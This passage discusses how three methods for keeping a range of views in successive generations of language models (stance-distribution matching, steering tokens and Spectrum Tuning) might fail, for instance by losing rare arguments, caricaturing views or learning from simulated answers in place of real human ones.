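Each method's design suggests how it might fail. If a developer applied stance-distribution matching with the same target in every generation, the penalty would pull the listed views back toward their target shares each time, but rarer arguments within a view could still gradually disappear. Steering tokens could keep a view's share constant while the text generated with the token became a caricature of that view. Spectrum Tuning needs real human answers to learn from, and if a developer replaced them with a previous model's simulated answers, the next model would learn to imitate a simulated shopkeeper instead of a real one.
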